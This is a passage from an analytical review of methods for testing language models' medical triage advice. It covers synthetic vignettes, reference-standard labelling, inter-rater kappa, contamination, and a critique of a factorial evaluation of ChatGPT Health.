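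Twenty pairs is a small test. A doctor who guessed would get about ten right, and a score would have to reach 15 to be clearly better than luck. A doctor who could spot the synthetic case 65% of the time would score that high in only about one test in four. Looking authentic is also a fairly low standard. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of model-written teaching cases. In five of them, readers had trouble telling these cases from human-written ones. But the review also found frequent errors in treatment, missing history and unrealistic timelines, and in one study students' satisfaction did not match experts' judgements of accuracy and safety.

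The second validation compared the accuracy of six models, most of them now old, on the two sets. The synthetic sets had the same number of cases with each tag as TRIAGE.

| Model | TRIAGE, 54 adult cases | Syn-STARTS, mean of ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |

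The correlation between the columns is 0.92, which Hagiwara and colleagues take as evidence that the synthetic cases can substitute for the expert-written ones. But much of that correlation comes from one weak model, Mistral 7B. Without it, the correlation among the other five models falls to about 0.55, and five points are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

A correlation also doesn't measure differences in the level of the scores. Claude Opus 4 got 34% of the TRIAGE cases wrong but only 8% of the synthetic ones, so the two sets give very different estimates of how often it fails. The synthetic narratives may be too easy, or some TRIAGE cases may be ambiguous or have wrong answers.

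Even a perfect correlation would show only that models perform similarly on two sets of written cases. Both sets derive from the same rule and describe one victim at a time in about 24 words. Real victims may be harder to triage because they are screaming, covered in dust or getting worse while the responder looks at someone else. Neither set includes these difficulties, so scores on the two could correlate even if models did worse with real victims. Comparing the synthetic cases with patients would require records from real disasters, and Hagiwara and colleagues generated cases because such records are scarce.

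### Set size and the balance of tags

Like GPT-4's scores, GPT-3.5's became steadier with larger sets, with a standard deviation that fell from 12.9 percentage points with 12 cases per set to 2.3 points with 200. These values are close to those expected from simple sampling. If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* cases, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 12 and 3 points here. A tester can therefore work out the necessary set size in advance, since halving the standard deviation takes four times as many cases.

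The balance of tags affected some models' scores. The sets matched to TRIAGE had 18 green, 11 yellow, 22 red and 3 black cases. When Hagiwara and colleagues used 14 of each instead, GPT-3.5's score fell from 85% to 78% and GPT-4's from 85% to 81%, while the other four models' scores did not change significantly.

This is the effect of case mix again, since a model's overall accuracy shifts with the mix whenever it is weaker on some tags than on others. Reporting accuracy for each tag avoids the problem, but only if each tag has enough cases, and three cases tagged black are too few.

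### Histories that are too tidy

People describe their symptoms messily. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, list features that make real clinical talk hard to process. A patient mentions "the small white pill", changes "two tablets" to one halfway through a sentence, or dates a problem to "since last week". Vignette writers tend to tidy this up because a vignette is meant to convey facts. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, avoided this by sampling real people's descriptions.

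Cases can also be too tidy because they include clinical findings that a person at home would not have. *Importance of Patient History* excluded only 12 of the 45 audit cases for having no physical examination or laboratory tests, so most of the set contains such findings. Case writers can avoid this. Another widely used set has 48 cases, each under 50 words and readable by a 12-year-old, according to *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage*.

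In the ChatGPT Health test, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote every scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and test results. Accuracy was 54.6% without the findings and 77.9% with them. In one scenario, a 24-year-old has had a sore throat for three days. When the vignette included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, all 16 responses correctly advised staying at home. Without those results, 13 of 16 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

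The added findings cut over-triage from 95% to 34% for patients who could stay at home, but under-triage of emergencies was slightly higher with the findings (56%) than without (47%). The emergency figures come from just two scenarios, so that difference could easily be chance. A set in which every patient arrives with test results would make the model look much less prone to over-triage than it is for people who have only their symptoms to report.

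Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the "clean clinical information" in their cases makes the test conservative, because real users leave things out. This is plausible for the emergencies but less obvious overall, since a vague message might also make a model more cautious.

### Details that give the answer away

A vignette can also make the answer too easy to find. In eight of the studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, model-written material had weaknesses such as leading wording or cues. The Syn-STARTS prompt practically required cues, because the narrative had to summarise the vital signs "that justify the triage tag". This guarantees that the case has an answer, but the AI being tested no longer has to decide which facts matter.

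The green cases may contain a cruder giveaway. When Hagiwara and colleagues tested the models, they called the green category "MINOR" and defined it by "relatively minor injuries". The two sample green narratives in their paper mention "minor scratches" and "minor scrapes". A model could get both right by matching the word "minor", without considering whether the victim can walk. An easy way to find such leaks is to run a simple word-counting program on the cases. If it predicts the tags nearly as well as the language models do, the wording reveals too much about the correct tag.

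Repetition makes leaks like this more likely. The synthetic narratives were about as long as the TRIAGE ones, but a set of 54 used 187 different words on average, compared with 310 for the TRIAGE narratives. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition comes from their third check, which works by keeping the narrative close to the vital signs. Freer writing would be harder to verify.

### Stereotyped patients

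If the prompt doesn't specify who the patient is, the model generates patients who are far from representative. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 vignettes of American patients across 18 conditions, then compared the patients with published US statistics for each condition.

In the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4, so models that reason at length before answering did no better and perhaps worse. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that it picked patients on the grounds that a disease is "more prevalent in" some group, without giving figures. This suggests that a model writing one typical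 patient at a time will choose the most commonly affected group nearly every time, even if that group accounts for only 40% of real cases.

The direction of the bias depends on the model and the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Chinese models tended to write about men, Han Chinese, and well-educated people with high incomes. In one model's hypertension cases, 79% of the patients were men, compared with 42% in national data.

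When the model that writes the cases also chooses each patient's age, sex and race, it can tie those traits to particular diseases. If nearly every patient with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) is a Black woman, a tester who finds poor advice for Black women can't tell whether the patient's identity or the illness caused it. The tester can avoid this by assigning age, sex and race with a program and letting the model write only the rest. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly gave every scenario the same combinations of race and sex.

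### When the writer and the test-taker make the same mistakes

A model that writes a test may do unusually well on it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation, mostly in languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program graded them instead, the advantage was smaller but remained. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in model-written tests and traced it to several causes.

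These results may not carry over fully to triage. Xu and colleagues found the least self-bias where models write fluently and with variety, and most vignettes are in English. A triage test with fixed answers also doesn't need a model to grade the replies.

Shared errors of medical judgement are a more serious worry. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If a model with the same misconception wrote the cases and set the answers, it would label such a patient as fit to wait, and the test would mark that advice as correct. A second model reviewing the cases helps only if it doesn't share the misconception. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that a critic with the generator's blind spots "may simply certify its own errors".

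Hagiwara and colleagues chose Llama to write the cases because it was not among the models under test. This is sensible, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that it offers limited protection against shared errors. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and the more accurate ones did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

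In Syn-STARTS, a program sets the standard for the tag, which is a better safeguard. Advice to the public has no five-step rule to program, so a clinician has to check those cases. A shared blind spot can also affect which patients the model includes, and neither kind of check will detect the patients it leaves out.

### Public cases and memorisation

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test case and its answer are in that text, the model may repeat the answer without working it out, a problem called contamination. The 45 audit cases have been public since June 2015. The 48-case set is also public, and scores on it have risen quickly. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (2024), Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues found that three leading models chose correctly between urgent and non-urgent care 92% of the time,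 compared with 71% for GPT-3 and 91% for physicians in earlier work. They did not test for contamination, so some of the improvement could come from memorized answers.

The best estimate of how much memory could raise scores comes from medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary multiple-choice test, models were on average 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. Even if memory explained that whole gap, it would add only about two points to the total score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions.

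This is only partly reassuring, because a model may deduce a question from distinctive answer choices without having seen it, or fail to reconstruct one it has seen. Withholding the answer choices roughly doubled the gap, to 14.5 points, so memory may matter more when a model has to answer in its own words.

Testers can also use cases that appeared after the model's training data ended. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the questions in *LiveClin* from recent case reports and found that GPT-5 scored as high as 45% on older cases but nearly 10 points lower on newer ones. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) took the cases in *LiveMedBench* from online medical forums, and 84% of the 38 models did worse on the newer cases.

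Neither result isolates the effect of memorisation, because medicine also changes. Yan and colleagues recovered much of the loss by giving the models relevant medical information, which suggests that missing knowledge explains a large part of it. New triage vignettes would allow a cleaner comparison, since the urgency of a stroke or a severe asthma attack changes little from year to year.

The one comparison of this kind in the Syn-STARTS data shows no sign of memorisation. Claude Opus 4 was released after TRIAGE became public, yet it did much worse on TRIAGE than on the new cases. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the two sets probably differ in difficulty.

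New cases also can't remove every advantage a model gains from training on similar ones. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), further training on standard medical benchmarks raised one model's score on held-out MedQA exam questions from 27% to 47%. A model that has read hundreds of vignettes in the usual format may likewise do well on a new one, but worse on a rambling message from a real user.

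Paraphrasing an old case takes less work than writing a new one, but the result is harder to interpret. A drop in accuracy could mean that the model was relying on the original wording or that the new wording is less clear. If accuracy holds, the model may have worked out the answer from the facts, or it may have memorized the facts and the answer together.

Changing a decisive fact is more informative. In the audit case of the boy who ate undercooked chicken, a tester could add that he is now hard to wake. A model that still recommends non-emergency care is either repeating the answer to the original case or missing a clear danger sign.

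Ramaswamy and colleagues collected the models' responses in January 2026 and have since published them along with all the vignettes. Anyone can now check their work, but later models may have trained on the cases. Researchers who repeat the test should therefore add unpublished variants and report the scores on them separately.

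## Deciding which answer counts as correct

A test score is the share of responses that match the reference standard, so a mistake in the standard looks the same as a mistake by the model. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, point out that clinical practice has no ideal way of triaging a patient. Testers still need a reference standard, and they get it from five main sources.

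### Where the answer comes from

One scenario from the ChatGPT Health test shows how the sources differ. A 45-year-old has had two spells of numbness in the left arm this week, each lasting about 15 minutes, and now feels well. The likely cause is a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke.

The quickest method is to let one clinician choose the triage level, often the person who wrote the case. Kopka and Feufel list studies that relied on a single physician or on their own authors. The label then records what one person would advise, without showing whether a colleague would agree. A writer who had a TIA in mind may also miss that the description also fits a trapped nerve.

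When a panel of physicians decides the correct answer, the result depends on how the tester combines their opinions. According to Painter and colleagues, some studies use the majority answer, some use the most severe one, and others have the physicians talk until they agree. If three doctors chose "24 to 48 hours", "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department" for the patient with the numb arm, the majority answer would be "24 to 48 hours" and the most severe would be "emergency department". Discussion could lead to either, depending partly on which doctor is most persuasive.

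Scoring answers against a written rule measures compliance with that rule, and anyone can check the result. Hagiwara and colleagues could use a program to apply START because the rule uses the same four tags as the test. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) compared advice on 50 vignettes with national guidelines, which seldom match a test's levels as closely. The English guideline on TIA, for example, requires immediate referral and specialist assessment within 24 hours of the first symptoms. On the ChatGPT Health scale, that falls between C (a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (the emergency department now).

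The triage level a nurse recorded is the decision a trained person made with the patient in front of them. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* is the plan for a Finnish study in which walk-in patients at 13 health care organisations use a symptom checker and an experienced nurse also triages them. The nurse may notice a slightly drooping face that the patient never mentions, so the recorded level can depend on facts the program did not have. It also includes any mistakes the nurse made, and nurses' mistakes were common in Sax and colleagues' data.

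Later events show what the patient turned out to need. They are good for finding missed emergencies, since a patient who is sent home and comes back with a stroke was probably under-triaged, but much worse for identifying over-triage. According to an American scientific statement, the risk of stroke in the first 24 hours after a TIA is about 4%. A standard based on strokes alone would count sending the other 96% to hospital as over-triage, although nobody could have picked them out in advance. Treatment adds to the problem, because a patient whose stroke the hospital prevented has the same outcome as one who never needed to go.

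### Asking a second panel

El-Osta and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking*, tested how much the answer key depends on who writes it. They used 139 vignettes that came with a triage level and three possible diagnoses. Three independent general practitioners wrote their own answers, which the researchers then consolidated with the original ones. Six people entered every vignette into Healthily, a symptom checker.

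Healthily scored significantly better against the consolidated answers than against the original ones, although neither the program nor its advice had changed. The second panel may have corrected mistakes in the first set. The score may also have risen partly because a standard that accepts either panel's answer is easier to meet. The researchers' summary, *clinical vignettes in benchmarking* (2022), reports that medical opinion varied significantly between the groups of general practitioners.

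Kopka and Feufel recommend a procedure based on this. Two panels of physicians rate the cases independently, each in its own focus group, and then discuss any differences until they reach a consensus. The independent ratings matter most because they can reveal when a panel has followed its most senior member. A single panel's unanimous answer would not show this, but a second panel with a different senior member may well disagree. Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that their framework as a whole takes more resources than the traditional approach. Many testers will not have two panels.

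### What kappa measures

Two doctors who guessed would still choose the same level some of the time, so the raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each triage level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

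Suppose two doctors sort 20 cases into emergencies and non-emergencies. They agree on eight emergencies and eight non-emergencies, or 80% of cases, and each calls a different two of the remaining four cases emergencies. Each doctor therefore calls half the cases emergencies, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Now suppose they agree on one emergency and 15 non-emergencies, with the same four disagreements. They still agree on 80% of cases, but each calls only three of the 20 an emergency. Chance agreement rises to 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and kappa falls to 0.22. Kappas from sets with different case mixes are therefore hard to compare.

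Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for three or more raters by counting how many pairs of raters agree. If three doctors are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and if one dissents, only one pair does. Suppose they label ten cases as C or D, with eight unanimous and two split. The average agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3)/10 = 0.87. If they used the two levels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.73. In their basic forms, both kappas give a disagreement between "stay at home" and "emergency department" the same weight as one between adjacent levels.

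Researchers usually call a kappa around 0.5 moderate and one above 0.8 almost perfect. El-Osta and colleagues reported 0.48 for triage recommendations. A low kappa casts doubt on the labels, because doctors who disagree about a case cannot all be right if it has only one correct level. A high kappa is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since three doctors who had learned the same outdated rule would agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

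### Who labelled the ChatGPT Health cases

According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' published replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy compiled the guideline evidence for each scenario. Ramaswamy and two co-authors then independently assigned each vignette either one correct triage level or two adjacent ones, and settled their differences by consensus. Their agreement before consensus, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90.

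As a rough guide, assuming that each range counted as its own category and that the raters used the categories in the same proportions as the final labels, a kappa of 0.90 means that pairs of raters agreed about 92% of the time. This would happen if one of the three raters dissented on about seven of the 60 vignettes. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.88 to 0.92, looks too narrow for 60 vignettes, which would give roughly 0.83 to 0.97 on the same assumptions. Using all 960 prompts would give the published interval, but the 16 versions of each vignette share a label, so counting them separately adds no information about the raters.

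The more important weakness is that the three raters worked from the same evidence. If the compiled guidelines omitted one that permits outpatient care, or a summary overstated a guideline, all three were likely to make the same mistake and kappa would stay high. They had also co-written the study whose results depended on the labels. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* avoided both problems by having separate groups of outside general practitioners write, enter and classify its 72 vignettes. The panel that classified the vignettes had not seen them before.

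Still, Ramaswamy and colleagues published their reasoning for every label, with quotations from the guidelines, in *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*. This is more than most studies offer, and it lets outsiders check each label.

### Scenarios with two right answers

Half of the 30 scenarios in the main set were edge cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues told a reviewer that the even split was a coincidence.

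| Accepted answer | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 4 | Sore throat with mild fever |
| A or B | 1 | Tiredness after a viral illness |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | Growing mole |
| B or C | 2 | First-ever headache |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | Sudden weakness on one side of the face (Bell's palsy) |
| C or D | 12 | Appendicitis, upper gastrointestinal bleeding |
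| D: emergency department now | 2 | Asthma attack, diabetic ketoacidosis |

Accepting a range of answers is often fair. Painter and colleagues give the example of a patient with ear pain whose reference answer is to see a general practitioner within three weeks. A program that suggests seeing a pharmacist within a week would be marked wrong if an exact match were required, even though its advice is safe. Schmieding and colleagues note that a new complaint may have more than one correct answer until tests are available.

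In this study, however, the ranges removed most of the hardest decisions from the count of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either C or D for 12 scenarios and counted 99.5% of the responses to those scenarios as correct. That left only two scenarios in which failing to send the patient to hospital was an error. After a reviewer objected to the small number, they tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but reported those results separately.

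Several of the C-or-D labels seem to exist because the scale has no level for "today". The guidelines cited for TIA, a suspected clot in the leg and gastrointestinal bleeding all call for assessment or a procedure within 24 hours. Read literally, C starts at 24 hours, and D means leaving for the hospital at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted both on the grounds that C is enough where a clinic can see the patient quickly, but the vignettes give no information about local clinics.

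The appendicitis case shows how far this stretches level C. The patient is 22 and has had pain for about a day. A study cited in the guideline document puts the risk of rupture at 2% or less for the first 36 hours and 5% for each 12-hour period after that. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore defend C only if a doctor sees the patient within the next 12 to 24 hours. But the model answered "within 24 to 48 hours", by which time the patient would have had symptoms for two to three days.

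The patient with gastrointestinal bleeding has passed a black, tarry stool after two weeks of daily ibuprofen, and his haemoglobin has dropped from 14.5 to 12.7. He scores 6 on the Glasgow-Blatchford scale, which estimates whether a bleeding patient will need hospital treatment. The American guideline suggests sending patients home at a score of 0 or 1, and the British guideline suggests considering this only at 0. The guideline document describes him as "categorically not a discharge candidate", but accepts C for places that can offer an endoscopy the next morning. A stricter panel could reasonably have labelled both this case and the appendicitis case as D, doubling the number of clear emergencies.

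The two versions of a scenario also share a label even when they contain different evidence. In one scenario, the patient has kidney disease and leg cramps, and only one version includes blood results. According to the written reasoning, only those results justify the emergency department (D), yet the label also accepts D in the version without them.

### Checking the asthma label

The only accepted answer for the asthma case is D. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing increasingly for 12 hours. They have used a rescue inhaler four times with only brief relief, but can speak in full sentences. The fuller version gives a peak flow (how fast the patient can blow air out) of 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. Oxygen saturation is 93% to 94%, the breathing rate is 22 and the heart rate is 102.

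Ramaswamy and colleagues base this label on the failure of the inhaler and cite two guidelines. One is an action plan for patients from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, with green, yellow and red zones. They place the patient in the red zone under two of its criteria. The first, that "quick-relief medicines have not helped", is debatable here because the inhaler did help for a while. The second, that symptoms are the same or worse after 24 hours in the yellow zone, cannot apply to an attack that began 12 hours ago.

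The patient's peak flow of 320 is 62% of 520, which is in the yellow zone because the red zone starts below 50%. Even a patient in the red zone should call a doctor first, and go to hospital if they are still in that zone after 15 minutes and haven't reached a doctor.

The British guideline, BTS/SIGN 158, recommends admission when a severe attack does not resolve after initial treatment. This patient has none of its signs of a severe attack: a peak flow of 33% to 50% of the patient's best, a breathing rate of at least 25, a heart rate of at least 110, or being unable to finish a sentence in one breath. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote a passage in which failure to respond to treatment "may warrant hospital referral", but their summary makes referral mandatory.

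The study also contains two incompatible interpretations of the patient's carbon dioxide pressure, 46 mmHg. The guideline document describes it as a normal value for venous blood that does not affect the label. A note in the supplementary tables describes it as elevated and, together with the low peak flow and oxygen, as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The first interpretation is better because the vignette describes a venous sample. In arterial blood, 46 mmHg would be alarming during an asthma attack, because fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide.

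C is still not a good answer, because someone who should be phoning a doctor now should not wait a day or two. The low oxygen and worsening course are good reasons to choose the hospital. But the guidelines support urgent same-day assessment, with the hospital as the safer option, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted C or D for other, similar patients. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the clinician who audited the benchmark also disagreed that D was the only defensible answer.

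That audit is weaker evidence about the labels in general. The auditor's answer fell within the accepted range for only 6 of 15 responses, but the researchers had selected those 15 because the auditor's first label was outside the range or differed from both AI judges' labels. The audit also relied on one physician, who was a co-author, so the critique has some of the same weakness as the original labelling.

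The reported under-triage rate for emergencies depends heavily on this one label. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that under-triaged an emergency, and all 28 chose C. If C had been acceptable, the rate would have been 16% (5 of 32) instead of 52% (33 of 64), and it would have been based on a single scenario.

### Checking the ketoacidosis label

The remaining scenario describes a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who has been thirsty, nauseous and urinating often since that morning. The guideline document compares the results with criteria that five diabetes societies agreed on in 2024. A patient must meet all of these criteria.

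| Criterion for diabetic ketoacidosis | Threshold | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose or known diabetes | 200 mg/dL or more | 320 mg/dL, known diabetes |
| Ketones in the blood | 3.0 mmol/L or more | 2.8 mmol/L |
| Acidic blood | pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L | pH 7.31, bicarbonate 18 mmol/L |

The patient narrowly misses two of the three diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis. This is another contradiction in the study, because according to the note in the supplementary tables, the results meet the criteria. The label is still sound, because ketoacidosis usually develops in less than 24 hours and needs insulin and fluids through a drip. A patient this close to the thresholds could be dangerously ill before a doctor's appointment the next day.

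D is harder to defend as the only correct answer for the version without test results. High blood sugar can cause thirst and frequent urination without ketoacidosis, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that someone with established type 1 diabetes would have a glucose reading. They argue that a realistic patient without one would have new-onset diabetes, which calls for a different vignette and answer. For the patient as written, a sensible first instruction is to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to hospital if they are high, but the four-level scale doesn't allow conditional advice.

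## Changing one feature of a patient at a time

A wrong reference standard invalidates an accuracy score, but it has less effect on a comparison between two versions of the same patient. If a model tells someone with abdominal pain to go to hospital, but reliably tells the same person to wait when the message adds that a friend thinks it is probably nothing, the friend's remark changed the advice, whichever advice was correct.

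### How crossing features isolates an effect

A factorial design tests every combination of several features, so that each can vary while the others stay the same. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used four features with two values each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every vignette. The features were the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender, a reassuring or alarming remark (present or absent) and a barrier to care (present or absent). Mount Sinai gives lack of insurance or transport as examples of a barrier.

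Eight of the 16 versions include the remark, and each is paired with a version that is identical except that it lacks the remark. For example, a Black woman with a barrier to care appears once with the remark and once without it, with the same symptoms both times. The average difference across the eight pairs estimates the effect of the remark. Neither race nor illness can account for the difference, because half the patients in each group are Black and the illness never changes. The remaining possible causes are the remark and the model's ordinary variation between runs, which tends to average out over many pairs.

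Researchers can't make this comparison with real messages, because patients whose relatives play down their symptoms may also be less ill or describe their symptoms differently. When a reviewer objected that the vignettes did not resemble what real users type, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had standardised the text to keep such differences out.

Crossing also takes fewer responses, because the same 16 responses give eight comparisons for each of the four features. A tester who started from one baseline patient and changed a single feature each time would need five responses to get one comparison per feature, and 40 to get eight.

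A crossed design can also reveal interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) crossed two sexes with six race labels in emergency department records and found preferences that appeared only in particular combinations. A test that varied sex and race separately could have missed them. Ramaswamy and colleagues could have looked for interactions too, but each of their eight planned tests examined only one feature. But each added feature doubles the number of responses needed, so a fifth would have taken their study from 960 to 1,920.

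### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Between January 9 and 11, five members of the research team entered the prompts on its website, starting a new conversation for each so that one version could not influence the next. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before replying.

Newer models have succeeded it. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the default for free users was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI said performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to American users in July. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Pulse Today that the company continuously updates the model, so the results below describe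 one product in one month.

Each of the 30 scenarios appeared both with and without test results and other findings, making 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions, which produced 960 responses in total. Half of the responses were to clear cases, which have one correct triage level.

| Correct level, clear cases | Scenarios | Correct responses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
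| A: stay at home | 4 | 45 of 128 (35.2%) | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 119 of 128 (93.0%) | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 123 of 160 (76.9%) | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 51.6% | Not possible |

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern an inverted U and attribute it to the model's tendency to rate cases towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that its training data may have contained too few examples of the extremes.

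Errors varied widely between scenarios. Among patients who could stay at home, 31 of 32 responses about rectal bleeding in a young adult over-triaged the patient, as did 20 about harmless palpitations, 19 about blood in the urine after exercise and 13 about a sore throat. The model sent none of these patients to the emergency department, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases*. At level C, 22 of the 35 over-triage errors involved Bell's palsy, a facial weakness that can look like a stroke.

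The emergencies were just as uneven, including the four textbook ones that Ramaswamy and colleagues added during peer review.

| Emergency | Under-triage with test results and other findings | Under-triage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
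| Bacterial meningitis (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures and ketoacidosis for the other five. The four added emergencies produced no failures in 128 responses, though the team ran them on January 27, when the model may already have changed. Including them in the main set would have made the under-triage rate 17% (33 of 192) instead of 52%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the testers picked, so neither is more natural than the other.

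These results also count against the idea that the model simply favours the middle urgency levels. It chose the most urgent level every time for the textbook emergencies, and too often for Bell's palsy. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest more specifically that the model recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is progressing. They may well be right, but the factorial design provides no evidence for this, because it isolates the effects of race, gender, remark and barrier, whereas a patient with asthma and a patient with a stroke differ in almost everything. Ketoacidosis also develops over hours, yet the model sent that patient to hospital all 16 times when the case included no test results.

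The model's replies about asthma repeatedly mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining to breathe. This stated reasoning suggests which details to test, but it can't establish that the detail about speech caused the error. A tester could check with a matched pair of cases, identical except that one omits that detail, and see whether the advice changes.

The model also had to state its confidence as a percentage. Its confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and this small gap seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others. Within a vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer, so a user could not have used low confidence to identify wrong answers.

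### What the four features did

Ramaswamy and colleagues planned eight tests, two for each feature. In clear cases where the correct level was C or D, they looked for under-triage. In edge cases, they counted how often the advice differed from the model's baseline answer for the same vignette.

| Feature | Under-triage in clear cases, without and with the feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Changed advice in edge cases, without and with the feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
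|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | 17.9%, 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) | 3.3%, 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0%, 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) | 7.1%, 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73 to 3.64) |
| Black patient | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 9.6%, 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Woman | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 7.5%, 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

Only the remark in edge cases had a statistically significant effect, and it remained significant after correction for running eight tests.

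The advice changed four times as often with the remark (32 of 240 responses) as without it (8 of 240). The odds ratio of 11.7 does not mean that a change was twelve times as likely. Odds are the number of responses that changed divided by the number that did not, so the raw odds ratio is (32/208)/(8/232), or about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case. Some cases are much closer than others to the line between two levels, and this variation makes the odds ratio within a case larger than the ratio across all cases together.

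The direction of the changes is less clear than the abstract suggests. It reports that when family or friends minimised symptoms, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, about what chance would produce. Those 40 include the eight shifts that occurred without any remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark were towards less urgent care. A reviewer summarised the remarks as false reassurance or alarm. If both kinds were present, pooling them hides the useful count, which is how many shifts followed the direction of the remark.

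Few of the shifts were errors by the study's own standard, because edge cases have two acceptable urgency levels. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the lower level. The finding is still worrying, since a friend's opinion should not decide whether someone with suspected appendicitis goes to hospital tonight or sees a doctor in two days.

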